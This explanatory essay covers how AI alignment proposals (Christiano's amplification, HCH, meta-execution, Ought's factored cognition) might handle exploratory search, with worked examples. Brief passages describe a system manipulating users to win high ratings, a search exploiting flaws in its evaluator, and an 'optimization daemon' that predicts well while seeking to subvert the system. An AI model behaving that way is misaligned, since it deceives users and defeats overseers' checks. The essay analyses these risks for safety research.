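# Reducing exploration to questions about what to try next

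## Open-ended search and the worker with little time

Exploratory search means working on a problem by trying things, because nobody knows beforehand which steps will be useful. Examples include looking for a proof of an unproved theorem, most scientific research, and much debugging. Such work is difficult for a family of proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. These proposals would build a strong system out of very many short pieces of work, each done by a worker, who is a person or a model with limited time and a limited view of the whole. This suits jobs that someone can divide in advance. For other jobs, Paul Christiano, the researcher most closely associated with the idea, and others suggest also asking the workers how to proceed, including which approach looks promising, what has failed, and what to try next.

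Decomposition means splitting a question into subquestions whose answers together answer it. This takes almost no effort when the question is what a million numbers add up to. A thousand clerks can each add a thousand of the numbers, and one more clerk can add the subtotals. Whoever plans the work doesn't need to look at any of the numbers first. The thousand clerks can work in any order, and nothing one of them finds changes what another should do.

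If the same clerks are given a conjecture that no known method settles, it is not obvious what even the first clerk should do. A finished proof, by contrast, is easy to split up. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes starts with any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds one. Some prime divides the result, and it cannot be on the list, because every prime on the list leaves a remainder of one. A few clerks could check that line by line in minutes. But multiplying the list together and adding one is nearly the whole idea, and until somebody had it there was no such line to hand out. People without the idea try something, see how it goes wrong, and use that to shape the next attempt. The search is exploratory because working out the list of subtasks is most of the job. Its length is irrelevant, since the clerks' column can be as long as one likes without making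 their task exploratory.

### Why anyone wants small pieces

This approach is attractive because it could make difficult tasks easier to supervise. Training a machine-learning system requires a signal of how well it is doing, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go, a program can compute it. For labelling images, a person can provide it. Neither works for setting economic policy, designing a transit system or guarding a large computer network, because one person can't do the task or take in enough of it to judge someone else's attempt. Waiting to see how a transit system turns out would give an accurate signal, but it would take about ten years. Developers therefore tend to train on a substitute they can measure now, such as how satisfied users say they are, and a system that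 optimizes this measure strongly enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Someone who cannot judge a whole transit plan can still estimate what it costs to maintain one line, or check another person's estimate. If people can demonstrate or check every short step of a large task, and a model learns from those steps, then people might supervise work too large for any one of them. The reasoning also stays visible, because workers who have only a few minutes and see only what came with the question cannot develop a plan privately over several weeks. But these limits also prevent anyone from spending weeks getting to know a problem, which is how people usually make progress on an unfamiliar one.

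### Amplification, distillation and HCH

In Christiano's example, a weak question-answerer called A receives the question "Which is more water-soluble, table salt or table sugar?" and replies that it does not know. A person then has twenty seconds and may ask A other questions. The person asks how to quantify water-solubility, and A replies that it is measured by how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much table salt dissolves in a litre, and A answers 360 grams. Asked the same about sugar, A answers 2 kilograms. The person divides one figure by the other and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

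This is called amplification, which means using many calls to a weaker question-answerer, A, to build a stronger one, which Christiano writes A⁺. A already had every fact in the final answer. The person supplied a division and chose the questions, which was easy because A's first reply indicated almost exactly what the other two should be.

The amplified system is slow, and it gets slower quickly if the helpers may call helpers of their own. If each makes two calls, *n* rounds take roughly 2ⁿ workers. Distillation reduces this burden by training a fast model to reproduce the slow system's answers, then using that model as the helper in the next round. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for a person H who works with several copies of a model X. Each run leaves a transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A), which contains the question, *k* subquestions with their subanswers, and the answer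 H gives after seeing them. X then trains on the pairs (Q, A). At the start X answers at random, so H gets no useful help. As X learns the easy answers, H can use them to reach slightly harder ones, so X is always training to match a combination of H and X that is a little smarter than X alone. A second model learns to imitate H's part so that the person has less to do. Because training discards the subquestions and subanswers, the finished X need not work through them and may well handle the problem in one piece.

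Their experiments used five toy tasks. In one, X had to find where a number ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times. This task decomposes exactly, because applying the shuffle 2*k* times is the same as applying it *k* times and then *k* times again. X learned such tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 sample decomposition steps per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. But a hand-written program played the part of H, with the method for splitting every task built in before training began. The authors say the experiments therefore don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

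One of the five comes a little closer to exploration. To find the shortest route between two points in a network, the program queries X for the first step, gets a second suggestion (sometimes just a random neighbouring point), and keeps whichever is closer to the destination. This is a search of a sort, conducted through questions about which step to take. It works because the program can always find out how far a point is from the destination, whereas someone looking for a proof seldom has a comparable measure of distance.

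In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2018), uses the name HCH for what amplification would give if it could be repeated forever with perfect copying. The name is a deliberately recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine, so he consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on. HCH can also be defined in levels. Level 0 is Hugh alone, level *n* is Hugh with a machine that returns the answers of level *n* − 1, and HCH is whatever the sequence settles on, if it settles. Christiano grants in the comments that the definition does not pick out a single system when the chain of questions never ends. Nobody can build HCH, but it is useful as a limit. If HCH could not do some job, we should not expect more rounds of amplification starting from Hugh to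 do it either.

Hugh has to pass on something smaller than what he received, or the copies never do any work. A commenter called Vaniver sketches how this might go for a mathematical conjecture. Hugh cannot prove it, but thinks he could if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for each of them separately. The copy who gets A wants Aa, Ab and Ac. Eventually some copy sees how to prove Aa, and the copies pass their results back up, with some reporting that they made no progress. The sketch is a good illustration of how a proof might be spread over many copies, but it doesn't explain how Hugh came up with A, B and C, which have to be true, provable and sufficient, and which he named before anyone had tried anything.

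Another commenter, cousin_it, asked what a finite version could achieve with one day of thinking per person, ten queries each and ten levels, which comes to more than a billion days of work. paulfchristiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if workers can pass each other pointers to large objects as well as plain text. He added that this is hard to know and that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

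Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, questioned the same point. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, imagines agents who each run for one day, long enough to get from arithmetic to algebra. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that can't be understood without calculus, unless they were blindly operating a machine that none of them understood. Christiano replied, in a response printed alongside, that they disagreed about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and that he hoped experiments on simple tasks would settle the question.

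The comments below show how much depends on the length of a worker's shift. One participant doubted that short-lived workers could replace a scientist who reasons for a year. A reply questioned whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, would do worse, since different people can consider different approaches and the constraints on each. The first participant conceded that a week could be enough, because workers could spend a day or two catching up and still have time for new work, but maintained that ten minutes would be too short. Workers with ten minutes could not absorb what the others had found, and would have to act as "human transistors", each carrying out a step of a computation that nobody understands.

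A research programme called factored cognition set out to test whether people can work this way. *Factored Cognition*, the project page of the non-profit research organisation Ought, explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, but during that time can delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of themselves, who each experience 15 minutes and can delegate in turn. Three layers of assistants would amount to about a million people and some 29 years of continuous thinking, with no one working for more than 15 minutes. The programme studies which difficult problems could be solved through small contributions from workers who mostly lack context and do not know the big picture. Its output, most of it from 2018 to 2022, includes software for splitting questions recursively, a relay in which people solved programming puzzles together,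 a study in which people evaluated arguments about film reviews one step at a time, and a toolkit for composing calls to language models.

### Questions about the problem and questions about how to go on

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, H supplied the subquestions. They note in parentheses that H might delegate even the task of identifying a useful subquestion once X is very sophisticated. The argument over exploratory search is largely about whether H can delegate that task.

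H might delegate two kinds of question. An object-level question is about the problem itself, such as how much salt dissolves in a litre of water or whether a certain number is prime. A strategy question is about how to proceed. For example, "What are the factors of 8051?" is an object-level question. One way to answer it is to divide by each prime in turn, which succeeds on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. Another is to look for a difference of two squares. The next square above 8051 is 8100, or 90², and the gap is 49, or 7², so the factors are 90 − 7 = 83 and 90 + 7 = 97. "Which of these approaches should I try?" is a strategy question, and a good answer to it saves nearly all the work. However, the second approach is this quick only when the two factors are close together, and someone who has not found them does not know whether they are.

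Finding an answer is also a different job from checking one. Checking the factors 83 and 97 takes a single multiplication, however long they took to find. Designers of search systems often give the two jobs to separate parts, a proposer that suggests candidates and an evaluator that judges them. According to one reply under Yudkowsky's critique, a system without creative insight could use this split to generate candidate solutions by brute force and judge each one, provided the judging is sound. Answers to strategy questions vary in how easily they can be checked. "Look for a difference of squares" can be checked in seconds by following it. "Try to prove these three lemmas" may take a year to check in the same way, and if the year produces no proof, the advice may have been bad or the work may have stopped too soon.

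People disagree about whether "what should be tried next?" is an easier question than the problem it serves, an equally hard one, or one that only experience can answer. Christiano and others who favour decomposition hold that workers can split it into smaller questions, like any other question. His scheme of meta-execution, in which copies of one agent keep answering "what should happen next?", depends on that view. Critics raise the regress objection, that a strategy question needs a search of its own, which needs another strategy question, and so on. Others think that a worker learns what to try by working on many problems and seeing what became of each attempt, and cannot simply pass that knowledge to another worker as the answer to a question.

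## Meta-execution: how copies of one agent plan their own reasoning

Meta-execution is Christiano's detailed proposal for having workers decide among themselves how to proceed. It starts with an agent A that competently pursues some set of values and uses many copies of A to build a stronger agent, Meta(A), with the same values. Meta(A) reaches a decision through a long series of small answers, each from a copy of A that sees only part of the situation, rather than by asking A for the decision directly.

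### From one hint to many questions

In 2016, Christiano described some simpler schemes before this one. In the simplest, one copy of A, the leader, has to respond to an observation. A second copy sees the observation first and is told to think about it and write a useful hint for the leader. The system then deletes the hint-writer and shows the leader both the observation and the hint. Christiano argues that the pair has twice as long to think as A alone, and that it shouldn't be hard to write a hint that is better than nothing.

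Suppose the observation is a request to factor 8051. The hint-writer could divide by a few primes and report how far it got, or it could write "8051 is just under 90², so look for a difference of two squares." The second hint answers a question about strategy, and the copy that wrote it had no other copy to consult. So even this first small step of amplification may depend on A being able to answer such questions alone and in one sitting.

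In the next version, the leader can create helpers and question them before acting. The hint scheme is a special case in which the leader creates one helper and asks only for a useful hint. A leader who writes the questions can also read the first answer before choosing the second question, which exploratory search requires. Christiano then lets every helper create its own helpers and lets messages contain pointers, which are labels leading to another agent. Agents can hold data, so a copy can pass on a whole book without having read it by sending a pointer to an agent that holds it. The last version adds a large external memory and lets agents run programs on it. Meta-execution is essentially a formal version of this.

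### What one copy sees and does

In meta-execution, a message consists of text and pointers to other messages or to agents. A tree of messages, each short enough to read, can represent any large object. A run starts with the message "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" Here [red] points to the agent's memory and [blue] to the input it has just received. A fresh copy of A at first sees only this message, so it can't tell whether [blue] is a greeting or an encyclopaedia.

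The copy then has four operations:

- It can look, which means following a pointer and reading the text there. Any pointers inside that text stay closed.
- It can spawn a new copy of A and get a pointer to it.
- It can send a message to an agent and see the reply.
- It can reply, which ends its own work and returns an answer to whoever asked.

In the accompanying code, which paulfchristiano published as *alba*, a person can take A's place and type these operations as commands. The command for asking a question both creates the new copy and sends it the message. The code exists to make the proposal precise. Its documentation describes the system as theoretical, with "deal-breaking problems" that would keep it from being aligned if anyone ran it with powerful AI.

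Meta-execution adds a level of indirection to an ordinary tree of questions, as Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains. In an ordinary tree, a worker reads the question and chooses an action, such as asking a subquestion. In meta-execution, a second tree of workers chooses the action by answering the question "What action should we take in context #1?" Here #1 is a pointer to the context, which the workers open only piece by piece, down to single letters if necessary. Ought describes this as understanding a computation ahead of time through careful planning. The Soar architecture, an older AI design, does something comparable when it sets up a subgoal to settle what to do next. In meta-execution, a step that never opens a pointer works for anything the pointer might lead to, so the system can save and reuse it. The workers may also be able to safely analyse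 text in fragments when reading it whole would make a worker malfunction.

The first copy replies with a message, but the system needs an action, so it asks what string the agent should output and then what state the agent should end up in. It reads the string by asking for the first character, then for the rest of the string. It reads a character by asking for its numerical code, and a number by asking whether the number is zero and whether it is even or odd. All of this can be reduced to yes-or-no questions, and if a copy answers one with anything else, the system can ask again. The new state doesn't have to be decoded this way, because a state is already a message.

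### Nothing changes, and everything costs

Messages and agents never change once they exist. A copy that sends "sort the list [purple]" should get back something like "the sorted version is [black]", and [purple] still refers to the unsorted list. In paulfchristiano's example for agents, someone sends a question to agent @7 and gets a reply from a new agent, @8, who remembers the exchange. A second question to @7 reaches an agent with no memory of the first, so anyone continuing the conversation has to address @8.

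Christiano keeps shared objects immutable so that A needs to know less at the start. If copies could overwrite these objects, each would need to know who else relied on an object and when it was acceptable to change it. Programs differ in their conventions about this, and somebody would have to build one set of conventions into A. When objects can't be changed, a copy only needs to work out what reply would be accurate and helpful. The drawback for exploratory search is that a failed attempt doesn't change anything the other copies can see, so they learn of it only if the copy that failed reports it and the copies in between pass the report on.

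Each run also has a budget, which in Christiano's example is 10⁹ operations for the first copy. Looking at something uses one operation, and so does sending a message. The sender must also give the recipient part of its own budget to work with, and the recipient can return what it doesn't use. A copy with nothing left has to reply immediately, though it can reply with an error message that explains the overrun and asks for more. Dividing the budget is therefore a strategy decision, since a copy that gives 900 operations to one approach and 50 to another is judging the first to be more promising.

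In one variant in Ought's taxonomy, an algorithm makes part of this decision instead of the workers. Every part of the tree stays open for workers to return to and improve, but each worker sees only one part, so the algorithm has to choose which part gets attention next. Ought suggests that cycling through all the parts repeatedly may be good enough if the only concern is that the answers eventually become good.

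### A short run by hand

Suppose the budget is 1,000 operations and the input is again the factoring problem. Looking and sending each use one operation. Replying must use none, since a copy with an empty budget must still reply. Christiano's rule also deducts none for spawning.

The first copy looks at [blue] and reads "Find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is [green]." It spawns a second copy, gives it 100 operations and asks for candidate approaches to [blue]. The second copy looks at [blue] and [green], sees that [green] is 8051, and replies "Two approaches are [purple] and [orange]." [purple] refers to the advice to divide by each prime in turn, and [orange] to the advice to look for a difference of two squares.

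The first copy opens neither and spawns a third copy, again with 100 operations, to ask which approach to [blue] is better to start with. The third copy looks at both approaches, [blue] and [green], and replies "[orange]". The first copy then gives a fourth copy 900 operations to carry out [orange] on [blue]. The fourth copy looks at all three messages and gets 83 and 97. To be safe, it asks a fifth copy for 83 × 97, receives 8051, and sends back a pointer to its answer. The first copy replies that the agent should output whatever that pointer refers to and stay in state [red].

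| Copy | Job | Looks | Messages sent | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Decide what to do | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Second | List approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Third | Compare approaches | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fourth | Carry out the winner | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Fifth | Multiply 83 by 97 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 4 | 14 |

The first copy has 986 operations left at the end, before the system uses some to read the answer character by character. That copy never saw the number 8051 and doesn't know what a difference of squares is. Choosing the approach took eight of the fourteen operations, counting two messages from the first copy and everything the second and third copies did. This was worthwhile, because division by primes, with one question per prime and one look at [green] by each recipient, would have taken 46 operations to reach 83.

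If [green] contains 8047 instead, a third copy that notices the number is just under 90² would again choose [orange]. But 8047 is 13 × 619. Division by primes finds 13 on the sixth attempt, while the approach it chose has to go through 227 squares, from 90² to 316². The third copy could have avoided the mistake by checking whether 90² − 8047 is a square, which it isn't. In the original run, though, the same check on 8051 would have solved the problem before any copy had chosen an approach. The rules of meta-execution don't specify whether the third copy should make that check, or how much effort it should put into the comparison.

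### What the scheme guarantees

Meta-execution can express any computation. Ought's argument for this uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one cell of a long tape at a time. Each worker carries out one step and needs to see only the current cell, and pointers link each cell to its neighbours. Enough workers can therefore run any program, including one that none of them understands.

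In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove a more exact result of this kind for language models. Their model can call itself on a subtask in a fresh context and gets back only the answer. For an input of length *n*, and S(*n*) at least *n*, such a model can solve any problem that a Turing machine can solve in 2^O(S(*n*)) steps while attending at any one time to an amount of text proportional to S(*n*). For a computation of T steps, each context holds the input plus a number of extra tokens proportional to log T, enough to record the step and tape cell it concerns. Calls may have to nest exponentially deep, and the model may repeat much of its work unless it stores earlier answers.

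This is a strong guarantee about what small pieces can add up to, but the proof starts from a machine that already solves the problem and shows how to divide its work. It doesn't help workers who still need to find such a machine. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues also supplied the method, by training one model on examples of backtracking search through logical formulas and another on game trees that an exact solver had produced for Go on a 4×4 board.

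Workers in meta-execution could eventually prove any provable theorem by running a program that generates every string of symbols in order of length and checks whether each one is a proof. This needs no insight, but even with an alphabet of only ten symbols there are 10¹⁰ strings of length ten, ten times the number of operations in Christiano's example budget. To get further, copies of A must ask better questions than "is the next string a proof?", and meta-execution leaves it entirely to A to judge which questions are better. Ought also distinguishes running a program from finding it. The framework could certainly run the right program, so if it fails on a problem, the reason is that short tasks could not come up with that program. Christiano and others argue that short tasks can come up with the right program even for creative work.

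### Question trees about method

In a spring 2018 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller, the head of Ought, gave several examples of thinking by decomposition and called reasoning about method in some ways the most important. He argued that if the system is to find very good solutions, its users will have to use it to look for a good decomposition, because they can't be relied on to hit on one directly. In his pattern, a user first asks what approach to take to problem #1, receives a pointer #2, and then asks for the result of executing approach #2 on #1. A larger budget for the first question may completely change the approach #2 points to, but the user's two questions stay the same. The user can also go up another level and ask how best to look for approaches.

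In an example from Ought's taxonomy, a worker has to estimate how many US dimes would fill a bathtub. The worker asks for a few ways to approach the task, gets a pointer to a list of five, and asks other workers to apply each of them. The worker then gets a pointer to the five results. Nobody had to judge which approach was promising because they tried them all, which is practical when each takes a few minutes of estimation.

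These trees are more illustrations than experiments. Stuhlmüller commented that the tree about method contained little more than a screenshot showed, and that fuller versions were on Ought's roadmap. In its July update, Ought (2018) reported only informal tests by single users of Mosaic, its web app for building question trees. Someone who builds a whole tree alone carries the context from each question to the next, which meta-execution forbids. Ought planned a trial with about five people to find out how much harder the work becomes when the workers are isolated. Stuhlmüller later admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in the talk. Examples such as numerical estimates split up the problem itself, whereas problems far beyond the abilities of the person in charge would call for general algorithms for learning and reasoning with concepts, which he thought were harder to get right.

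When Ought moved from people to language models, its basic recipe was simpler than meta-execution. In *recursive amplification*, a chapter of Ought's tutorial, the model answers all its subquestions in parallel, so no answer can affect what it asks next. The chapter leaves as exercises for the reader choosing questions in sequence and letting the model decide whether to ask another or to answer.

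A later system, described in *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), comes closer. It keeps a long prompt outside the model's context window and lets the model inspect pieces of it and call itself on them, much as Christiano's copies follow pointers. The models could handle inputs more than ten times longer than their context windows. Wang (2026) reproduced the system with two open models in *Think, But Don't Overthink*. One level of recursion improved accuracy on complex tasks, but a second level lowered it and in one case contributed to a rise in running time from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

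The closest modern relative of meta-execution is DOLORES, an agent that also divides up the work of planning. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) gives the example of counting tie-breaks in a list of volleyball scores. The model writes a short program but leaves out the pattern for recognising a tie-break. It passes that gap to another call, which can look up the rules and test several patterns. On four benchmarks of multi-step questions, long documents and research-style searches, DOLORES beat the strongest competing method by 24.8% on average. A version with 8 billion parameters outperformed every rival built on a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family in more than half of the comparisons. This is good evidence that models benefit from handing out planning in small pieces. However, the prompt helped the model decide which pieces to hand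 out, since it included worked decompositions that the researchers had derived from people's accounts of how they would tackle such tasks.

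## The case that strategy questions can be broken down like any others

Christiano made this case most fully in the comments under *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. Another participant asked how short-lived workers could figure out how to upload a human mind to a computer and run it at 10,000 times normal speed. The participant thought this would take the equivalent of at least a year of general reasoning by a competent scientist, no matter how the work was divided. Christiano replied by going through what the scientist would do during that year.

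Part of the year would go to considering different approaches, which different people can do with some loss of efficiency. Evaluating one approach means checking it against many constraints, going through its steps and building models of the relevant phenomena. Building a model means considering several hypotheses, and testing how well a hypothesis fits the data means comparing it with many separate observations. Each comparison is a small question, such as whether the hypothesis predicts one particular measurement. The participant agreed with all of this and objected only to very short shifts.

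If Christiano is right, "which approach looks promising?" breaks down into ordinary object-level questions within a level or two. For brain uploading, one worker might ask whether a certain microscope can resolve the connections between nerve cells, and another how long it would take to scan a whole brain. "What has failed?" breaks down into questions about where each attempt stopped and whether the same obstacle would stop the others. A worker with these answers is in much the same position as the person comparing the solubility of salt and sugar, although somebody still has to think of the approaches.

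### Sampling in place of insight

People sometimes think of a good approach suddenly and can't explain how they found it. Christiano's proposal doesn't require an explanation. Many workers each make a suggestion, other workers evaluate every suggestion, and the system keeps the best. This is brute-force search, but it can search the suggestions people would actually make, which are much more likely to be useful than arbitrary strings of symbols.

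The number of workers needed depends on how rare the insight is. If one worker in 50 would come up with the right idea, then 200 workers working independently will produce it at least once with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If only one in a billion would think of it, the system needs a billion suggestions on average, and if no worker ever would, more sampling doesn't help.

*Amplification Discussion Notes*, which reports an online chat between Christiano, Stuhlmüller and two others, discusses how workers might produce suggestions. They could start from a random human example, or build a new example by analogy to one they know. Christiano wants a model to learn the whole range of suggestions people would make, not just copy the ten it has seen. If suggestions are expensive to collect, he proposes, though he isn't sure about it, asking workers a strategy question instead. They would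 see some successful designs and be asked for "a procedure that can produce additional successful designs".

Sampling also makes the evaluator's job much harder, because the rarer good suggestions are, the more accurate the evaluator has to be. Suppose one suggestion in a million is good, and the evaluator always recognises a good one but wrongly accepts one bad suggestion in a thousand. Out of a million suggestions, it will accept about one good one and a thousand bad ones.

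These errors might not be random. A search for whatever the evaluator rates highly can turn up a suggestion that exploits a flaw in the evaluation, which Christiano describes as an attack on the evaluating process. He points out that the system can put far more work into evaluation than into the search. For him, the question is whether amplification can build a secure enough evaluator. In the chat, one participant asked whether sampling from human suggestions would make such an evaluator unnecessary. Christiano didn't see a good way to avoid the problem, because human-like sampling makes harmful suggestions less likely but doesn't eliminate them.

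For Christiano, a secure evaluator must know whatever the proposer knows. If the process that designs a bridge knows of a dangerous weakness, the evaluator must know of it too. If neither knows, he counts the weakness as an honest mistake. He doesn't think amplification is supposed to prevent such mistakes, since a human assistant doing their best could make them too. The participant who had asked about sampling also raised an intermediate case, in which a proposer that is slowly becoming more intelligent starts to favour designs that satisfy some rule of thumb before it understands that the rule works through a harmful side effect. Christiano agreed that this can happen and was willing to accept it.

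This standard concerns safety, but exploratory search also needs an evaluator that can recognise a promising approach before anyone has carried it out. Christiano's closest example is the search for elegant proofs. Workers want a score that is higher for lines of inquiry that succeed. They try many concepts, perhaps including elegance, and test how well each separates good lines from bad. They also ask what else they would infer from a proof being "elegant", to make sure they are happy to reason with the concept.

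This method answers "which line of inquiry looks promising?" with another round of suggesting and evaluating. That is reasonable when workers know the outcomes of many past lines of inquiry, but on an unfamiliar problem they may have very few to draw on. Stuhlmüller asked what would happen if the useful concepts were far removed from anything the person in charge understands, and added that examples don't help much here because they always use familiar concepts. Christiano had already said that he had no general answer.

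### Why he thinks the questions come to an end

Evaluating a suggestion may require its own search. If that search is as hard as the original, the reduction is circular. Christiano argues that it isn't, because the searches inside an evaluation are "easier in a qualitative sense".

His example is a hypothesis that workers have adopted only because its calculations predict well. It might contain what he and Yudkowsky call an optimization daemon, a process with goals of its own that could predict accurately while looking for a way to subvert the system. To rule this out, workers have to understand the reasoning inside the hypothesis, including the searches the daemon runs to make sense of the world, but they don't have to repeat the search that found the hypothesis. Each of the daemon's searches is smaller than that one, because the daemon was only one of the many candidates it covered.

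Christiano says that this allows an induction, though he doesn't write one out. One way to do it is to give every task a difficulty *d*, which is a whole number from zero upwards. Assume that:

- a single worker can do any task with *d* = 0;
- workers can do a harder task by collecting suggestions and evaluating them, and every search inside those evaluations has a smaller *d* than the task itself.

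So workers can do every task. A task of difficulty 5 leads to searches of difficulty 4 at most, those lead to searches of difficulty 3 at most, and the chain has to stop because difficulty is a whole number that can't go below zero. If some task's evaluation includes a search just as hard as the task, the proof fails for that task and for everything that depends on it.

So the argument rests on the premise that evaluating a suggestion always breaks down into easier work than finding it. This is true for the factors of 8051. Christiano gives a reason to believe it for daemons: the smaller searches sit inside the larger one. He gives no comparable reason for "is this approach promising?" A suggestion to try three lemmas doesn't contain the steps of a proof that nobody has found yet, so workers can't find those steps by examining the suggestion more closely.

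He can avoid this difficulty by having workers carry out every approach, as in Ought's bathtub example, and evaluate only the finished solutions. With unlimited work, answering a strategy question only saves effort, so a bad answer wastes time but doesn't rule out success. This version of the argument doesn't require good judgement about strategy, but it does require secure evaluation of solutions and an absurd number of workers.

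### A game of naming tasks

To explore whether decomposition is feasible in general, Christiano suggested a game. A critic names a task that seems hard to decompose, and Christiano offers a decomposition. The critic can then pick any of the resulting subtasks as the next challenge. The critic is looking for a task that is too hard for one worker and that nobody can split. Christiano said his intuition came from playing this kind of game, and that it seemed very hard to get stuck.

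In one exchange, the task was to interpret a slightly ambiguous twenty-word sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. Christiano's first worker considers every way to split the sentence in two. For each split, the worker asks what each part could plausibly mean and what each pair of meanings could mean when joined. Other workers judge how plausible a joined meaning is, for example by considering its consequences or how else a speaker might have expressed it. Christiano conceded that he would have to go much deeper to reach the second reading the critic had in mind, and perhaps search a very large database of usage.

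In *Amplification Discussion Notes*, Stuhlmüller gives a stranger task, the command "Gyre a farbled bleg", along with data from which someone could in principle learn the words. Christiano's workers would ask what each word means, and about the idioms and the grammar. They would then look up definitions, or propose some and check how well these match the uses they can find. The workers again replace a flash of understanding with many guesses and a way to check them.

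The game is useful because it makes a critic specify what can't be split. It is weaker as evidence that everything can be split, since Christiano writes out only the top of each tree, nobody runs the rest, and he can already read the sentence that his workers are supposed to decipher. The critic also noticed that the defender can hardly lose, because whatever task causes trouble, the defender can say that the workers will learn to do scientific research and invent the tools they need. Christiano replied that this shouldn't be necessary. An ordinary learning system that masters the task must use some mechanism, and the workers should use the same one. He accepted that they would sometimes have to guess and check, as with a random circuit of 20 logic gates hidden in a box.

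### Why the tree can be slow

Christiano acknowledged that working through the whole tree for the sentence would be exponentially slow. If no worker can look up an earlier answer, a sentence of *n* words produces 3ⁿ⁻¹ questions about what some phrase means. For twenty words that is 3¹⁹, or 1,162,261,467, not counting questions about how to join the meanings. But a twenty-word sentence contains only 210 different phrases, if a phrase is any unbroken run of words, so almost all of those questions are repeats.

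He accepts such trees because nobody has to run them. In amplification as OpenAI describes it, people break each task into pieces that the system has already learned to do. Only a handful of workers are active at any time, and the trained model replaces all the levels below them. The model would answer a question about a familiar phrase directly, however many questions the full tree would have needed.

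A commenter under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* objected that falling back on brute-force search meant giving up on competing with faster systems. Christiano replied that the hypothetical tree was never meant to be competitive. Its efficiency affects how many rounds of amplification are necessary, but he expected the speed of training to depend mainly on how quickly the model can learn new things. The commenter also pointed out that when searching for a good move in a game, the results of one branch may be relevant to another. Christiano replied that a worker who needs a result from another branch can rerun that entire branch. This would be impractical for human workers in an office, but it makes no difference to a model that has learned what the branch would return.

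This approach depends on the model being able to learn the subtasks. Christiano's condition was that learning all of them must not be much harder than learning the task directly. A critic offered the counterexample of predicting some property of a molecule. A worker who knows quantum mechanics would ask for a simulation, and learning to reproduce the simulation may be much harder than learning to predict the property. Christiano replied that the workers needn't use quantum mechanics and should look for whatever structure lets an ordinary model make the prediction. If nobody can understand that structure, he said, someone has to argue separately that it is safe.

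The condition is demanding when a subtask is to collect and evaluate a billion suggestions. A fast model that reproduces the result has to go straight to the suggestion that would have won, so it needs much the same insight that the search was supposed to replace. This can happen. Christiano modeled amplification on AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, in which a neural network learns to predict the moves that a slower search would choose and then guides a stronger search. Yudkowsky objected that the rules of Go determine who has won, which keeps the whole process on course, while a system that consults only itself has no outside check on how well it is doing. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he thought that even people who each had only a short time would eventually converge on good enough answers.

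### Cubes with the same digits

A puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, makes a good task for Christiano's game because the obvious approach works badly. The digits of 345³ = 41,063,625 can be rearranged to give two other cubes, 384³ = 56,623,104 and 405³ = 66,430,125. 345³ is the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged into exactly three cubes, counting itself. The goal is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged into exactly five.

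The first worker asks for an approach, and somebody suggests taking the cubes in order, rearranging the digits of each in every possible way, and testing whether each result is a cube. The first worker then asks how much work this would take. A cube with eight digits has up to 8! = 40,320 arrangements, which a computer can handle easily, but a cube with twelve has up to 12! = 479,001,600. Nobody knows yet how many digits the solution has, so the approach looks risky.

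The next strategy question is "What makes this approach slow?" A worker who looks at a few of the arrangements will report that almost none are cubes. That suggests starting from the cubes instead, and there are only 9,999 positive cubes below 10¹². Comparing every pair would take nearly 50 million comparisons, which is a great improvement, but the workers still need a way to tell whether two cubes are rearrangements of each other.

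So a worker asks, "What stays the same when digits are permuted?" The answer is the number of times each digit occurs. Another worker, asked how to write this down so that matching cubes look identical, suggests sorting the digits. All three cubes in the puzzle's example then become 01234566. Cubes with the same sorted digits can go into the same group, so nobody has to compare cubes in pairs.

The remaining questions are routine:

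1. What are the cubes of the numbers from 1 to 9,999?
2. What are the digits of each cube in sorted order?
3. Which cubes have the same sorted digits?
4. Which groups have exactly five members, and what is the smallest cube in any of them?

The workers can't tell that a group has exactly five cubes until the group is complete. Rearranging a number's digits doesn't change how many there are, so a group of twelve-digit cubes is complete once the workers have gone through all the twelve-digit cubes, the last of which is 9,999³. The smallest cube in a group of exactly five is 5027³ = 127,035,954,683. The other four are the cubes of 7061, 7202, 8288 and 8384, and all five have the sorted digits 012334556789.

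No single worker needs to see more than a small part of this, and the decisive question, "What stays the same?", doesn't mention cubes. Mathematicians ask it about all sorts of problems, so a worker could keep a list of fifty such questions and give each to a different copy. Most would lead to nothing useful, but that would hardly matter because each takes little work. Checking a method is easy too, because the puzzle includes a test case. A method that works must give 345³ as the smallest cube in a group of exactly three. This example is about as favourable to Christiano's argument as one can be, since a stock question leads to the idea and a known answer confirms it. Anyone who already knows the solution can also leave the dead ends out of the tree. Workers who didn't know it might spend a long time on the arrangements first.

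### The forecast

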